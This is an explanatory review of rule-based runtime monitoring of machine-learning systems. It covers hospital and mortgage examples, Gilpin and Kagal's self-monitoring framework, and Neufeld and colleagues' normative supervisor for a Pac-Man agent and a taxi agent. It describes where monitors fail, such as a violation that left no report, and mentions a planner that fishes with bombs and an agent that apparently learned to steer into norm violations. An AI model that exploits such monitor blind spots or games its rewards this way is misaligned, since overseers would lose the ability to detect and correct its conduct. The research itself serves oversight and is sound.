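# Knowledge-based monitoring of machine-learning systems: using explicit rules to check black-box behaviour

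## What it means to check a learned system against rules

Knowledge-based monitoring checks a machine-learning system while it is in use. Someone writes rules in a formal language that the system's outputs must satisfy, and a separate program checks each output against them. Because this doesn't require understanding how the system arrived at an output, the method may suit neural networks, which have too many parameters for anyone to follow, and commercial products whose makers keep the workings secret.

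Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, gives the example of a program that recommends treatments based on patient data. Its developers train it on data from several hospitals so that it performs as well as possible on the general task. The program is then used in one hospital, whose protocols may differ from practice elsewhere. Good results in training therefore don't show whether its recommendations are acceptable at that hospital. Onnes does not specify a protocol, but a simple one might be that doctors must not give a certain drug to patients with severe kidney impairment unless a kidney specialist has approved it.

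### The terms

The recommender contains a learned policy, which is a function obtained by training that maps a system's situation to the action it takes. Here the situation is the patient's data and the action is the recommended treatment. The recommender is also a black box to the hospital, meaning that people can observe its inputs and outputs but its internal computation is hidden or too complex to follow.

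A norm is a statement of what ought, ought not or may be done, by whom and in which circumstances. Onnes distinguishes this sense from the statistical one, in which a norm is what usually happens. Norms come in two kinds. A regulative norm obliges, forbids or permits something, as the ban on the drug does. A constitutive norm has the form "X counts as Y in context C" and links observable facts to the terms that other norms use. The ban mentions severe kidney impairment, but a laboratory report contains only numbers, so the hospital needs another rule, for instance that a filtration rate below 30 counts as severe impairment under its protocol. Another hospital could set a different threshold and keep the same ban.

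A monitor is a program, separate from the learned system, that compares that system's behaviour with a set of norms written in a formal language, called the norm base, and reports violations. It depends on a labeller, which turns raw data about a situation and an action into facts the norms can refer to. Enforcement means acting on the monitor's finding by blocking, replacing or penalising an output.

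### The checking loop

Suppose the program recommends the drug for a patient with a filtration rate of 24. The monitor receives a copy of the program's input and output, such as a row of laboratory values and a drug code. The labeller converts these into three facts: the rate is below 30, the recommended action is the restricted drug, and the file contains no specialist's approval.

The monitor then derives what the norms require for this patient. Under the constitutive norm, the rate counts as severe kidney impairment, so the ban applies. The exception does not, because no approval is on file. The monitor has now derived that the drug is forbidden here and observed that the program recommended it, so it reports a violation. The hospital decides whether the monitor then logs the violation for later review, warns the doctor, withholds the recommendation, or replaces it with a permitted treatment.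 A false alarm does little harm if the monitor only writes to a log, but much more if it withholds treatment.

The final comparison is the easy part. Even when every rule is correct, a monitor can report a violation that did not occur, for example if the specialist approved the drug by telephone and nobody entered the approval in the file. *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018), a survey of the field, describes a general form of this problem. It calls a monitor partial if there are two different traces it cannot tell apart, a trace being the recorded sequence of states, actions and results that the monitor reads. The designer can give a partial monitor more information. If that is impossible or too expensive, the designer can instead weaken the norm until the monitor can detect every violation of it, but then the rule depends partly on what data are available.

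### Where the rules come from, and why data cannot replace them

Onnes places this loop in a framework of four processes. First, people turn their expectations of the system, the prescriptions, into a formal, knowledge-based model. Second, developers train a statistical model on data. Third, the trained model produces predictions or decisions from new inputs. Fourth, the monitor uses the model of the prescriptions to deduce whether the outputs conform, given those inputs. Only the monitor applies the prescriptions, so the hospital can revise its protocol without retraining the recommender.

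The four processes also run at different rates. People write the prescriptions in advance, while the recommender and the monitor work continuously. If the recommender keeps learning from the cases it processes, training must also run almost continuously, and guarantees based on earlier tests weaken. Onnes considers monitoring especially helpful in this case.

Onnes rejects replacing handwritten prescriptive rules with a second model that learns from records what proper treatment looks like. A model fitted to data of normal behaviour is descriptive, meaning that it represents the process that produced the data. The recommender is already such a model, so a second one would be similar to it and would not provide the outside standard that the comparison needs. In the hospital example, if doctors at the training hospitals routinely gave the drug to patients with failing kidneys, both models would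 represent this as normal and neither would raise an alarm.

Training the second model only on decisions that complied with the local protocol would still require the protocol, because someone would need it to identify those decisions. Onnes makes a related point about loans, where the training data do not necessarily contain what counts as a fair decision, so the monitor needs information that the lending model lacks. These arguments are conceptual and untested by experiment, and they do not rule out using learned models to help people draft rules. They do show why a rule's authority must come from something other than frequency. For the same reason, Onnes has the monitor's users decide what is right, and the monitor applies their decision.

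### From values to testable norms: the Glass Box

Many expectations are less concrete than a treatment protocol, and a program cannot test an output for "fairness". *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a two-stage method for such cases. In the interpretation stage, people translate a value into norms and the norms into requirements that concern only the system's inputs and outputs. They record each step, and the context in which it holds, as a constitutive "counts as" norm, a form taken from the philosopher John Searle and later logicians. In the observation stage, people check the system against the requirements by monitoring, simulation or formal proof. The "glass box" is the set of limits on the inputs and outputs of a system that itself stays opaque.

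Their worked example is a system that decides on mortgages, where fairness can mean fairness between bank and customer, between customers, or over time. One norm they suggest for fairness between bank and customer is that the bank should grant a mortgage if the monthly payments come to less than 30% of the customer's expected income. This norm is easy to monitor because each application can be checked on its own. It forbids only refusals below the 30% threshold, so granting a loan with payments at 40% of income would not violate it.

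Fairness between customers is harder to check. Under the suggested norm, customers in the same five-year age bracket, with incomes no more than $100 a month apart, should get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. Checking this requires data on many applicants, and Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each decision with all earlier ones becomes very inefficient. The norm also has a logical problem that they do not discuss. If an applicant earning $3,000 must get the same decision as one earning $3,100, who must get the same decision as one earning $3,200, the same reasoning applies at each higher income. With enough applicants, the bank would have to give everyone in the age bracket the same answer.

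How tight the box is also matters. Capping the mortgage rate at one and a half times the central bank's rate works in ordinary years, but the cap becomes very hard to keep to when the central bank's rate falls to zero. A cap of two percentage points above the central bank's rate avoids this but may be too loose to guarantee much fairness. Aler Tubella and colleagues say in their abstract that a system inside the box is guaranteed to adhere to the value, but this can hold only relative to the chosen interpretation of that value. They do not claim that their mortgage norms are the best, but they ask whoever chooses the norms to state them so that others can dispute the choice.

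### Anomaly detection and proof before deployment

Rule-based monitoring is easily confused with two better-known techniques. One is anomaly detection, which looks for cases that depart from a model of normal behaviour, as when a bank searches for fraud by comparing a card payment with the customer's usual amounts, places and times. It can flag a correct treatment for a rare disease, which breaks no protocol, and miss a bad prescribing habit that half the staff share. Onnes notes that low probability is also a poor measure of how unusual a case is, because each case becomes less probable as the number of possible cases grows. A conflict measure addresses this by testing whether the values within a single case fit together. Computer security has long made a similar distinction. Dastani and colleagues describe one tradition that searches for evidence of known attacks and another that searches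 for departures from normal use. The first relies on explicit knowledge of what is unwanted, and in that respect is closer to a norm base.

In static verification, the analyst tries to prove before deployment, from a formal specification of the system, that no possible run violates the norms. A successful proof covers cases that have not yet happened. However, no such specification is available for a black box, and in other cases the proof takes too much computation. Run-time monitoring needs only the behaviour as it occurs, but its findings apply only to the cases it has seen. A month without violations at the hospital does not prove that there will be none next month, and if the monitor only writes reports, a patient may receive the drug before anyone reads them. Onnes nevertheless prefers the run-time approach, because flagging an occasional output takes less effort than working through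 every input the system could receive.

### Explaining an output and justifying it

A doctor who asks why the program recommended the drug may want an explanation of what made the program produce this output, such as which laboratory values influenced it most. Or the doctor may want to know whether the recommendation is proper, which calls for a justification. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of findings from the social sciences, defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe the process that led to it.

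According to Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Henin and Le Métayer regard explanations as descriptive and intrinsic, because they transfer knowledge from the system to the person, and justifications as normative and extrinsic, because judging an outcome to be good requires reference to something outside the system, such as a legal or ethical norm. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a refused loan. "The system took your age into account" may be a true explanation, but under anti-discrimination law it does not justify the refusal. To justify it, the bank would have to show how the decision follows from its policy, for instance a rule that the loan must end before the applicant retires. On this account, a monitor's finding can supply material for a justification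 without any explanation of the model.

Tajouri and colleagues disagree in part. They deny that a justification must refer to an external norm, and they add that it must seek the recipient's agreement. Their case study of French university admissions gives this objection some support. Rejected applicants mostly did not dispute that the national platform, Parcoursup, was lawful. They judged it by another norm, that good students deserve a place at the university of their choice, so proof of legality did not answer their complaint. Only the narrower sense of justification is workable for a monitor, because a program can test whether a decision conforms to a norm but not whether a patient or an applicant will accept that norm. Muralidharan and Savulescu do not require persuasion, but they too want more than a verdict of conformity. They define algorithmic justifiability as an algorithm's ability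 to provide understanding of why its decision is correct.

Conformity also reveals little about motive or mechanism. Tajouri and colleagues point out that a justification may appeal to a norm that played no part in the system's design. For example, a company that rejects job applicants by postal address may cite support for the local economy when the real effect, or purpose, is to exclude poorer candidates. *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI* (Sileno, Boer and Van Engers, 2018) describes a hypothetical medical device that predicts appendicitis from the length of the patient's little toe. A monitor that checks only the diagnosis would pass the device whenever the diagnosis happened to satisfy the rules.

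### From software agents to learned components

Most of these ideas are older than their application to machine learning. They come from research on multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs, called agents, act in a common environment. A typical example models the firms in a supply chain as agents. Dastani and colleagues trace the interest in norms to when the field was still called distributed artificial intelligence. Nicholas Jennings argued in 1993 that commitments and conventions are the foundation of coordination between agents, and Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz published an early study of social norms for agents in 1995. A designer who controls every agent may be able to build the system so that violations cannot happen. This is not possible in an open system, where different owners contribute agents and nobody can inspect them all, so someone has to watch what the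 agents do and compare it with the norms.

An agent from an unknown owner is in effect a black box, so the researchers had to work from external behaviour long before neural networks made this problem common. They wrote norms in deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), in temporal logics and in "counts as" rules, and they studied both single central monitors and groups of monitors that share observations. By 2018 Dastani and colleagues were citing self-driving cars as a reason the subject had become more pressing. In the same year Sileno and colleagues proposed the name "normware" for computational artifacts that specify norms. They illustrate the need for it with an automatic planner that is rewarded for catching fish and penalised for effort, and whose best plan is therefore to fish with bombs. This plan correctly solves the problem the planner was given, so the missing constraint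 has to come from a level of decision-making with a wider view of the consequences.

In *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, Gilpin and Kagal (2019) designed a monitor for components of this kind and tried it on two tasks. It judged whether scene descriptions were reasonable, as a check on image-recognition software, and whether a vehicle's planned actions were reasonable. *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems* (Gilpin, 2019) shows the steps on the phrase "a wall crossing the street". A parser picks out the actor (a wall), the action (crossing, a form of movement) and the object (the street), and stores them as triples of subject, predicate and object. The monitor adds everyday knowledge from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts. It then applies rules, one of which requires that whatever moves must be animate or have something to propel it. A wall on its own fails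 this test, while a tree that hits a car in a storm passes, because a storm can propel a tree. The rule language, AIR, records the rules behind each conclusion, and the monitor uses this record to compose a sentence explaining its own verdict, but not why the vision software produced the description.

The rules for vehicles came from the Massachusetts driving manual. Gilpin and Kagal tested all 24 combinations of four traffic-light states, three motions and the presence or absence of a pedestrian, and the monitor judged every one correctly. On 100 scene descriptions, half of them reasonable, it was right 82% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. It probably did better on the vehicle cases because they were already labelled in nearly the same terms as the rules, whereas it had to parse each scene description and search for relevant knowledge before it could apply any rule. A hundred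 people recruited online also rated 40 of the explanations, giving them an average of 3.94 on a scale from 1 (not convincing) to 5 (very convincing), though a convincing explanation may accompany a wrong verdict.

The perfect score on the vehicle cases is weaker evidence than it looks, and Gilpin and Kagal expect accuracy to fall once a working vehicle requires more complicated rules. Neither test included a learned system. Gilpin had no deployed system to monitor and wrote the cases by hand, drawing on interviews with potential customers, so the figures measure how well the parser and the rules reproduce a person's labels.

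## A Pac-Man player forbidden to eat ghosts

Unlike Gilpin and Kagal, a group from TU Wien in Vienna and the Australian research institute Data61 attached a monitor to a policy that a program had learned. The program plays a version of the arcade game Pac-Man in which it must not eat ghosts. In their 2021 paper, *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues call the monitor a normative supervisor.

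Pac-Man moves through a maze eating food pellets and loses if it collides with a ghost. After it eats one of two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" and Pac-Man can eat them. A food pellet is worth 10 points and a scared ghost 200. Eating all 97 food pellets wins the game and adds 500 points, losing subtracts 500, and each time step subtracts 1. The two ghosts, one blue and one orange, wander at random. The highest possible score is 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts, so training on the score alone strongly rewards eating them. The ban on eating ghosts comes from a 2019 study by Noothigattu and colleagues. It has no moral importance, but it is a convenient test because it conflicts with the score and anyone can count the violations.

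### A filter in front of the policy

The player learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to the rewards that follow. It used Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the program can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays well afterwards. After each move in training, the program moves its old estimate towards the reward it received plus its estimate for the new situation. The maze allows too many situations to store one by one, so the program computes Q as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance between Pac-Man and some object, and training adjusts the weights. The learned policy is to take the action with the highest Q.

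At each step, one module of the player works out where everything is and lists which of the moves North, South, East, West and Stop are open to Pac-Man. Neufeld and colleagues put the supervisor between this module and the policy. The supervisor deletes the moves that would break a norm, and the policy picks the remaining move with the highest Q. The supervisor therefore changes the play only where the policy would otherwise have broken a norm.

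This arrangement combines monitoring with enforcement, and it needs more access than the hospital's monitor did. Someone must be able to shorten the list of actions the policy chooses from, which is impossible with a commercial product that outputs only its final decision. The supervisor does not need the Q-values, though.

### Defeasible deontic logic

Neufeld and colleagues write the norm base in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation whose rules can have exceptions. The drug ban from the hospital example illustrates its parts. A fact is a plain statement about the case, such as that the patient's filtration rate is 24. A strict rule has no exceptions, such as the rule that a rate below 30 counts as severe impairment. A defeasible rule holds unless something successfully opposes it. The ban is a defeasible rule: if the impairment is severe, the doctor must not give the drug. A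 defeater can block a defeasible rule but cannot establish a conclusion itself. A specialist's approval is a defeater because it lifts the ban without obliging the doctor to give the drug. A superiority relation determines which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. For example, the hospital might add a rule that the doctor must give the drug if the patient would otherwise die, and rank it above the ban.

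A theorem prover called SPINdle derives the conclusions, proving each obligation in three phases. It must first find an argument, which is a rule for the obligation whose conditions all hold. It then collects the counter-arguments, which are the rules for the opposite conclusion. Finally, it must rebut each counter-argument by showing either that one of its conditions fails or that a stronger rule applies.

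Suppose the patient has a rate of 24, has no approval on file, and does not need the drug to survive. The ban applies. The approval and the life-saving rule could counter it, but the conditions of both fail, so SPINdle proves that the doctor must not give the drug. If there is an approval on file, the defeater applies and nothing outranks it, so the proof fails. If the patient would die without the drug, SPINdle can prove the obligation to give it, because the ban still applies but ranks lower. If the hospital had forgotten to rank these two rules, SPINdle would prove neither obligation.

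### Why Pac-Man must not move North

Now suppose Pac-Man is at position (2,3) and a scared ghost is at (2,4), the next cell to the north. A translator, which does the labeller's work, turns the state of the game into three facts: Pac-Man is at (2,3), the ghost is at (2,4), and the ghost is scared. Three rules matter here:

1. Pac-Man must not eat the ghost (defeasible, with no conditions).
2. If Pac-Man is at (2,3) and the ghost is at (2,4), the ghost is in Pac-Man's north range (strict).
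3. If the ghost is scared and in north range, and Pac-Man must not eat it, then Pac-Man must not move North (defeasible).

SPINdle uses the two positions and rule 2 to infer that the ghost is in north range. Rule 1 has no conditions, so it applies, and no rule requires or permits eating the ghost, so nothing overrides it. All three conditions of rule 3 now hold. No rule requires or permits moving North either, so SPINdle proves that the move is forbidden, and the supervisor deletes it from the list.

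The ghost also moves, in a direction that can't be predicted, so the rules treat it as in north range if it is in the cell to the north or one step from that cell. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), a longer journal version of the work, gives the example of a ghost at (2,5), which could step down just as Pac-Man steps up. For the same reason, Pac-Man must not stop at (2,3) while the ghost is at (2,4). South, East and West stay on the list unless walls block them.

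Rule 3 reverses the natural "counts as" norm, which is that moving North counts as eating the ghost. From the natural version, SPINdle would never derive a ban on moving North, so the move would pass the filter. In a later dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) explains that reversing the norm solves this for prohibitions but not for every obligation. If Pac-Man had a duty that either of two moves would fulfil, a rule deriving the moves from the duty would make both obligatory. Because Pac-Man can make only one move at a time, each obligation would then forbid the other move. Neufeld proposes instead to suppose that each move in turn has happened and check whether any obligation is left unfulfilled. This covers more norms and lets people write them more naturally, but SPINdle has to run once for every possible move, whereas the original design usually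 needs one run per step.

Speed matters because the player consults the supervisor before every move. The translator writes range rules only for the current positions, so the theory rarely exceeded 50 rules in the 2022 tests, and SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most. The labelling is unusually easy because the game supplies exact coordinates. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that in a more complex setting, the verdicts can be only as accurate as the system's information about its surroundings.

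### When every move breaks a norm

Sometimes no permitted move is left. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil by giving each move a score:

score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

To compute the score, the supervisor adds the assumption that the move is obligatory and runs SPINdle again. It ignores the conclusions and reads the log, where SPINdle classes each rule as applied, defeated or discarded (because its conditions fail). Rules against the move conflict with the assumption, so they appear as defeated. The supervisor chooses the move with the highest score and uses the policy to break ties. The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who held that when commands in the Vedas conflict, the one that conflicts with the fewest others is preferable.

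The score counts norms without weighting them. For example, a car might have only two options, to drive straight on or to swerve. One rule forbids driving on, because the car would hit a pedestrian. Two rules forbid swerving, one because of a solid line on the road and the other because the car has not signalled. If the car drives on, one rule is defeated and two are applied, which gives a score of 2 − 1 = 1. If it swerves, the score is 1 − 2 = −1, so the supervisor would have the car drive on and hit the pedestrian.

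A designer can get round this by writing an important norm several times. With two copies of the rule that protects the pedestrian, both options score 0 and the policy chooses between them by expected reward. With three copies, swerving scores 1 and the other option scores −1. But if a third minor rule against swerving could also apply, the designer would need a fourth copy, so the designer must know in advance how many minor rules can apply at once. Neufeld tried this method in the dissertation by adding a second ban on eating the blue ghost. In 1,000 games Pac-Man ate 2 blue ghosts and 34 orange ones, compared with 23 and 20 under the simple ban.

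Another weakness is that the count uses defeated rules as a stand-in for violated ones. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on norms for such players, distinguishes the two. An exception defeats a norm, whereas a violation is a failure to comply with a norm that no exception has defeated. SPINdle's log lists a rule as defeated in either case. This doesn't affect the choice of move if the exception holds whatever Pac-Man does, because every move then loses the same point. But in general, Neufeld could not prove that the original procedure always finds the move with the fewest violations, since the result depends on how people write the "counts as" rules. The slower alternative has such a proof, but it also only counts violations.

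### Six tests of 100 games

Neufeld and colleagues trained two policies. The "safe" policy did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones during training and learned to avoid them all, while the "hungry" policy did and learned to eat the scared ones. They ran each policy with and without the "vegan" norm base, which forbids eating any ghost. They also gave the hungry policy a "vegetarian" norm base, which protects only the blue ghost, and later added a norm about dangerous places.

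| Policy | Norm base | Games won | Average score (highest) | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | None | 88% | 1189.4 (1526) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hungry | None | 87% | 1503.5 (2133) | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Safe | Vegan | 89% | 1193.39 (1526) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry | Vegan | 92% | 1211.67 (1350) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hungry | Vegetarian | 94% | 1413.8 (1742) | 0.01 | 0.79 |
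| Hungry | Vegetarian, with danger norm | 87% | 1336.2 (1747) | 0.00 | 0.88 |

For the hungry policy, the vegan norm base reduced the number of ghosts eaten in 100 games from 170 to none. The average score fell by about 292 points, close to what the scoring rules imply. Eating 1.7 fewer ghosts per game lowers the average by 340 points, while five more wins in 100 games, each worth 1,000 points more than a loss, raise it by 50. Pac-Man therefore lost few points other than those for eating ghosts. The safe policy needed little correction, as Pac-Man ate five ghosts in 100 games without the supervisor and three with it.

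Noothigattu and colleagues had built the ban into the training of their own player, which ate 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1268.5 on average. The supervised safe policy ate just as many and scored slightly less, so the supervisor was no improvement on training by these measures. Its advantage was that people could read its norms and change them separately from the policy.

### The violations that remained

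A filter that deletes every forbidden move can fail only if no permitted move exists or if the rules do not recognise a violation, and both happened. In the vegan game, Pac-Man had no permitted move when two scared ghosts trapped him between them in a corridor or, more rarely, when a single ghost blocked the only way out of a dead end. In the 2022 version, Neufeld and colleagues prove that the rules forbid every move only in these situations, because two ghosts cannot block three or more open directions.

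Pac-Man ate a single blue ghost in the vegetarian game, and the cause was different. Pac-Man and the ghost entered the cell of a power pellet at the same moment. The game makes ghosts scared right after Pac-Man moves, but before it determines which of the two eats the other. When the supervisor checked the move, the ghost was not yet scared, so no rule forbade it. The proof does not cover this case, because the move did not violate the norm base. Neufeld notes in the dissertation that the incident also left no violation report. Someone who read only the reports, and not the game's own count of eaten ghosts, would have concluded that Pac-Man complied in every game.

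Violation reports are still useful for the cases that the supervisor does recognise. Each report is a file with a time stamp and the state of the game. By studying the violations, the researchers identified four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. Without changing the policy, they then added a norm that Pac-Man must not enter danger, and "counts as" rules under which moving towards one of these places while a ghost is near that place counts as entering danger.

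With this norm Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts, which prevented one violation in 100 games, but its wins fell from 94% to 87% and its average score from 1413.8 to 1336.2. Chance alone could produce a gap of seven wins between two runs of 100 games, and the larger tests in the journal version did not reproduce that gap.

### The larger tests of 2022

For the journal version, the researchers trained the player on 250 games instead of 100 and ran each test for 1,000 games. The hungry policy ate 1,740 ghosts without the supervisor and 43 under the vegan norm base, a reduction of more than 97%, though not the perfect record of the earlier 100 games. Its win rate was almost unchanged, falling from 90.9% to 90.7%.

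In the vegetarian game, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts with or without the danger norm. It won 89.3% of games without the norm and 90.1% with it, so the norm no longer appeared to reduce wins. Neufeld and colleagues put this down to the extra training. For example, a better player has no need to enter the dead end, because it contains no food pellets. Compliance thus depended on the policy as well as the supervisor, and the weaker player was more informative to test because it got into situations that the better one avoided.

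Two stricter norm bases showed how a filter can harm a policy that does not take it into account. The first forbade Pac-Man to enter the cells with the power pellets, so ghosts never became scared. Pac-Man could still win without entering those cells, but although it ate no ghosts, it won only 13.9% of its games. The ban created new places where ghosts could trap it. The policy also still ranked the move into the forbidden cell highest, and when the supervisor deleted that move, the next best was sometimes Stop, so Pac-Man stood still until something in the game changed or a ghost killed it. The second norm base forbade whole regions around the power pellets, which put some of the food out of reach, so Pac-Man lost every game.

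Other tests added exceptions. Under an "all-or-nothing" norm base, Pac-Man could eat freely for the rest of a game once it had eaten one ghost. To let the supervisor keep track of this, the researchers added a fact that persists after a violation and triggers a defeater. Pac-Man broke the norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. In a variant that permitted only further ghosts of the same colour, it broke the norm 57 times and ate 68. Neufeld and colleagues consider both violation rates significantly higher than under the simple ban, where Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts, and suggest that the player learned from the permitted rewards to get into situations where it would break the norm. This explanation is plausible, but differences of 12 and 14 in 1,000 games could also be due to chance.

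The last addition was a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when another obligation has been violated. The standard example from philosophy is that Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. The rule here was that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. The researchers took a recorded position in which every move was equally bad and ran the supervisor on it again with the new rule. It now recommended only Stop, because every other move would break two norms. They worked through only this one case and did not measure how Pac-Man plays whole games under the rule. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds the supervisor in answer set programming, another rule language.

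### Punishing violations during training

A filter acts at the last moment, so it cannot steer Pac-Man away from a trap several moves ahead. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, therefore also uses the supervisor's verdicts in training. The player learns from both the game score and a norm reward, which is −1 whenever SPINdle proves that the chosen action is forbidden in the current situation and 0 otherwise.

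The player can combine the two estimates by adding them, with a weight w on the norm estimate, and choosing the action with the highest total. Or it can put the norm estimate first, keeping only the actions that score best on it and using the game estimate to choose among them. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies do best on the norm reward. Changing the penalty from −1 to −10 multiplies every policy's norm value by ten, so their order stays the same. If the player adds the estimates, however, choosing w raises the same problem as choosing the penalty, since a penalty of −10 with weight 1 has the same effect as a penalty of −1 with weight 10.

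Neufeld first tested this in a five-by-three-cell maze with one ghost, using 9,000 games for training and 1,000 for testing. The norm now required Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under "counts as" rules, eating a person was not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person. Adding the rewards and ranking them gave identical results.

| Punishment in training | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
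|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Yes | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| No | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0.000 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The filter alone prevented every violation, but Pac-Man won many fewer games because blocking a move in such a small maze often leaves it nowhere safe to go. With punishment alone, the score stayed up, but Pac-Man still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. With both, Pac-Man won most often and ate only one ghost, again in the power-pellet case. Neufeld compares the filter to a car that has to turn round when it reaches a private road, whereas a driver who knew of the ban could have planned another route from the start.

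In the larger maze, the filter alone did not reduce wins, but it no longer prevented every violation. In 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts with the filter alone, 34 with punishment alone and 21 with both, and it won 90% to 92% of games in all three tests. Neufeld presumes that punishment did better than the filter because the player learned to avoid some of the traps between two scared ghosts, though the difference of nine ghosts could also be chance. The punished player added the rewards together in these tests. When Neufeld ranked them instead, Pac-Man stayed in its starting position, where it could never break the norm.

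Training by punishment also limits the player to norms that its features can represent. Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts and retrained the punished player, but it ate only 18 of them in 1,000 games. Its features counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour, so it could not learn to treat blue and orange ghosts differently. The filtered player used the same features and ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones, because the supervisor received the colours separately. When Neufeld gave the punished player a feature for each colour, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones. An owner who expects to revise the rules therefore has a strong reason to keep the filter, whatever training adds to it.

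The fixed penalty is also cruder than the lesser-evil score. An action that breaks a norm but fulfils the contrary-to-duty obligation receives the same −1 as an action that breaks both, so the player does not learn to prefer the first. Neufeld suggests penalties that grow with the extent of the violation.

### How far the transparency goes

Neufeld and colleagues describe their approach as transparent, which is accurate for the supervisor's verdicts. Someone who asks why Pac-Man did not move North can see the facts and rules that led to the ban. In the benevolence version, the reasoning goes from the move to eating a blue ghost, to eating a person, to a lack of benevolence, and a critic can dispute any step. Someone can also reproduce a verdict by feeding the state saved in a violation report back into the supervisor.

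The trace ends with the list of permitted moves. When the ghost is to the north, the supervisor permits South, East and West, and the player picks the one with the highest Q. In this player Q is only a weighted sum, so a patient person could work through the arithmetic, but the supervisor neither uses nor records it. If a deep neural network computed Q instead, the supervisor would work the same way, but the choice among permitted moves would be much harder to explain.

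This gap also affects the account of violations. When two scared ghosts trap Pac-Man, the report correctly shows that every available move was forbidden. But the policy had chosen the corridor several steps earlier, from a list of permitted moves. The supervisor's verdict depends only on the current state and the norms, so the report would be the same whether the policy had learned to hunt ghosts or had entered the corridor by accident.

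## A taxi agent that reports which rules it broke

The Pac-Man supervisor's log contained the facts and rules behind each verdict, but only a programmer was likely to read it. In *Normative Narrator* (2026), Neufeld and van Berkel rebuild the supervisor so that it also produces explanations in English. Their normative narrator filters a simulated taxi's possible actions before the learned policy chooses among them. A user can also give it a situation and an action, and it reports which norms the action breaks and how the action compares with the alternatives.

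The taxi comes from a standard test environment for reinforcement learning, the Farama Foundation's *Taxi*. On a five-by-five grid, the taxi must collect a passenger at one of four places and deliver them to another. It can drive in four directions, pick up or drop off. A delivery earns 20 points, an illegal attempt to pick up or drop off costs 10, and every other step costs 1. An episode, meaning one attempt at the task, ends with the delivery or after 200 steps. Neufeld and van Berkel added rain that can develop into a hurricane, a shelter, and a home that may be at risk of flooding. They then wrote these norms:

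- A hurricane counts as an emergency.
- Being at the shelter counts as being in a safe place, and so does being at home if there is no flood risk.
- In an emergency, the taxi must be in a safe place.
- If the taxi must be in a safe place and is not, it must head towards one.
- If the taxi has a passenger, it must be at the destination, unless it has permission not to be.
- If the taxi must be at the destination and is not, it must head towards it.
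- In an emergency, the taxi has permission not to be at the destination.

### Answer sets with obligations

The narrator applies these norms with deolingo, a tool that adds obligations and prohibitions to answer set programming. In answer set programming, people describe a problem with if-then rules, and a solver looks for answer sets. An answer set is a collection of statements that satisfies every rule and contains only statements the rules support.

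Cabalar and Moar illustrate this with a light bulb in *deolingo*. The light is on if the power is on and nothing shows that the bulb is broken. A blow may or may not break the bulb. The power is on, and someone has hit the bulb. The solver finds two answer sets, one in which the light is on and one in which the bulb is broken. It rejects a collection in which both are true, because no rule supports the light being on once the bulb is broken.

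The condition "nothing shows that the bulb is broken" is weaker than "the bulb is known to be intact". The norm about the taxi's home uses the weaker negation, so home counts as safe whenever the narrator has no evidence of a flood risk. If the labeller lacked flood data, the taxi could wait out the hurricane in a house that was about to flood.

For any statement p, deolingo adds O(p), meaning that p is obligatory, and F(p), meaning that p is forbidden. Both are separate from p, so an answer set can contain O(p) without p. Suppose there is a hurricane and the taxi is on the road. The solver derives that there is an emergency, and from this it derives O(atSafety), the duty to be in a safe place. The taxi is at neither the shelter nor home, so no rule supports atSafety and the duty is unfulfilled. The solver therefore derives another duty, O(toward(atSafety)).

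### Duties that arise from broken duties

The duty to head towards safety is a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) traces the logical problem with such obligations to a paradox that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre set out the logic behind deolingo in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, where they show the problem with another well-known example. A cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. The owner builds a fence. A white fence is now obligatory, and since a white fence is a fence, a fence is both obligatory and forbidden. Standard deontic logic has an axiom that nothing can be both, so it treats this ordinary pair of norms as a contradiction.

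Cabalar and colleagues weaken the axiom. In their logic, O(p) and F(p) cannot both hold when nothing is known about whether p is true. If the owner has not yet decided about the fence, being both obliged and forbidden to build one is a real dilemma, and the program has no answer set. Once the fence is built, the owner has broken the ban, and both statements can hold.

The ban has to stay in force after the violation. If the solver withdrew it, there would be no violation on record and no grounds for a fine. For the same reason, a taxi halfway to the shelter is still breaking the duty to be in a safe place, even though it is doing the best it can.

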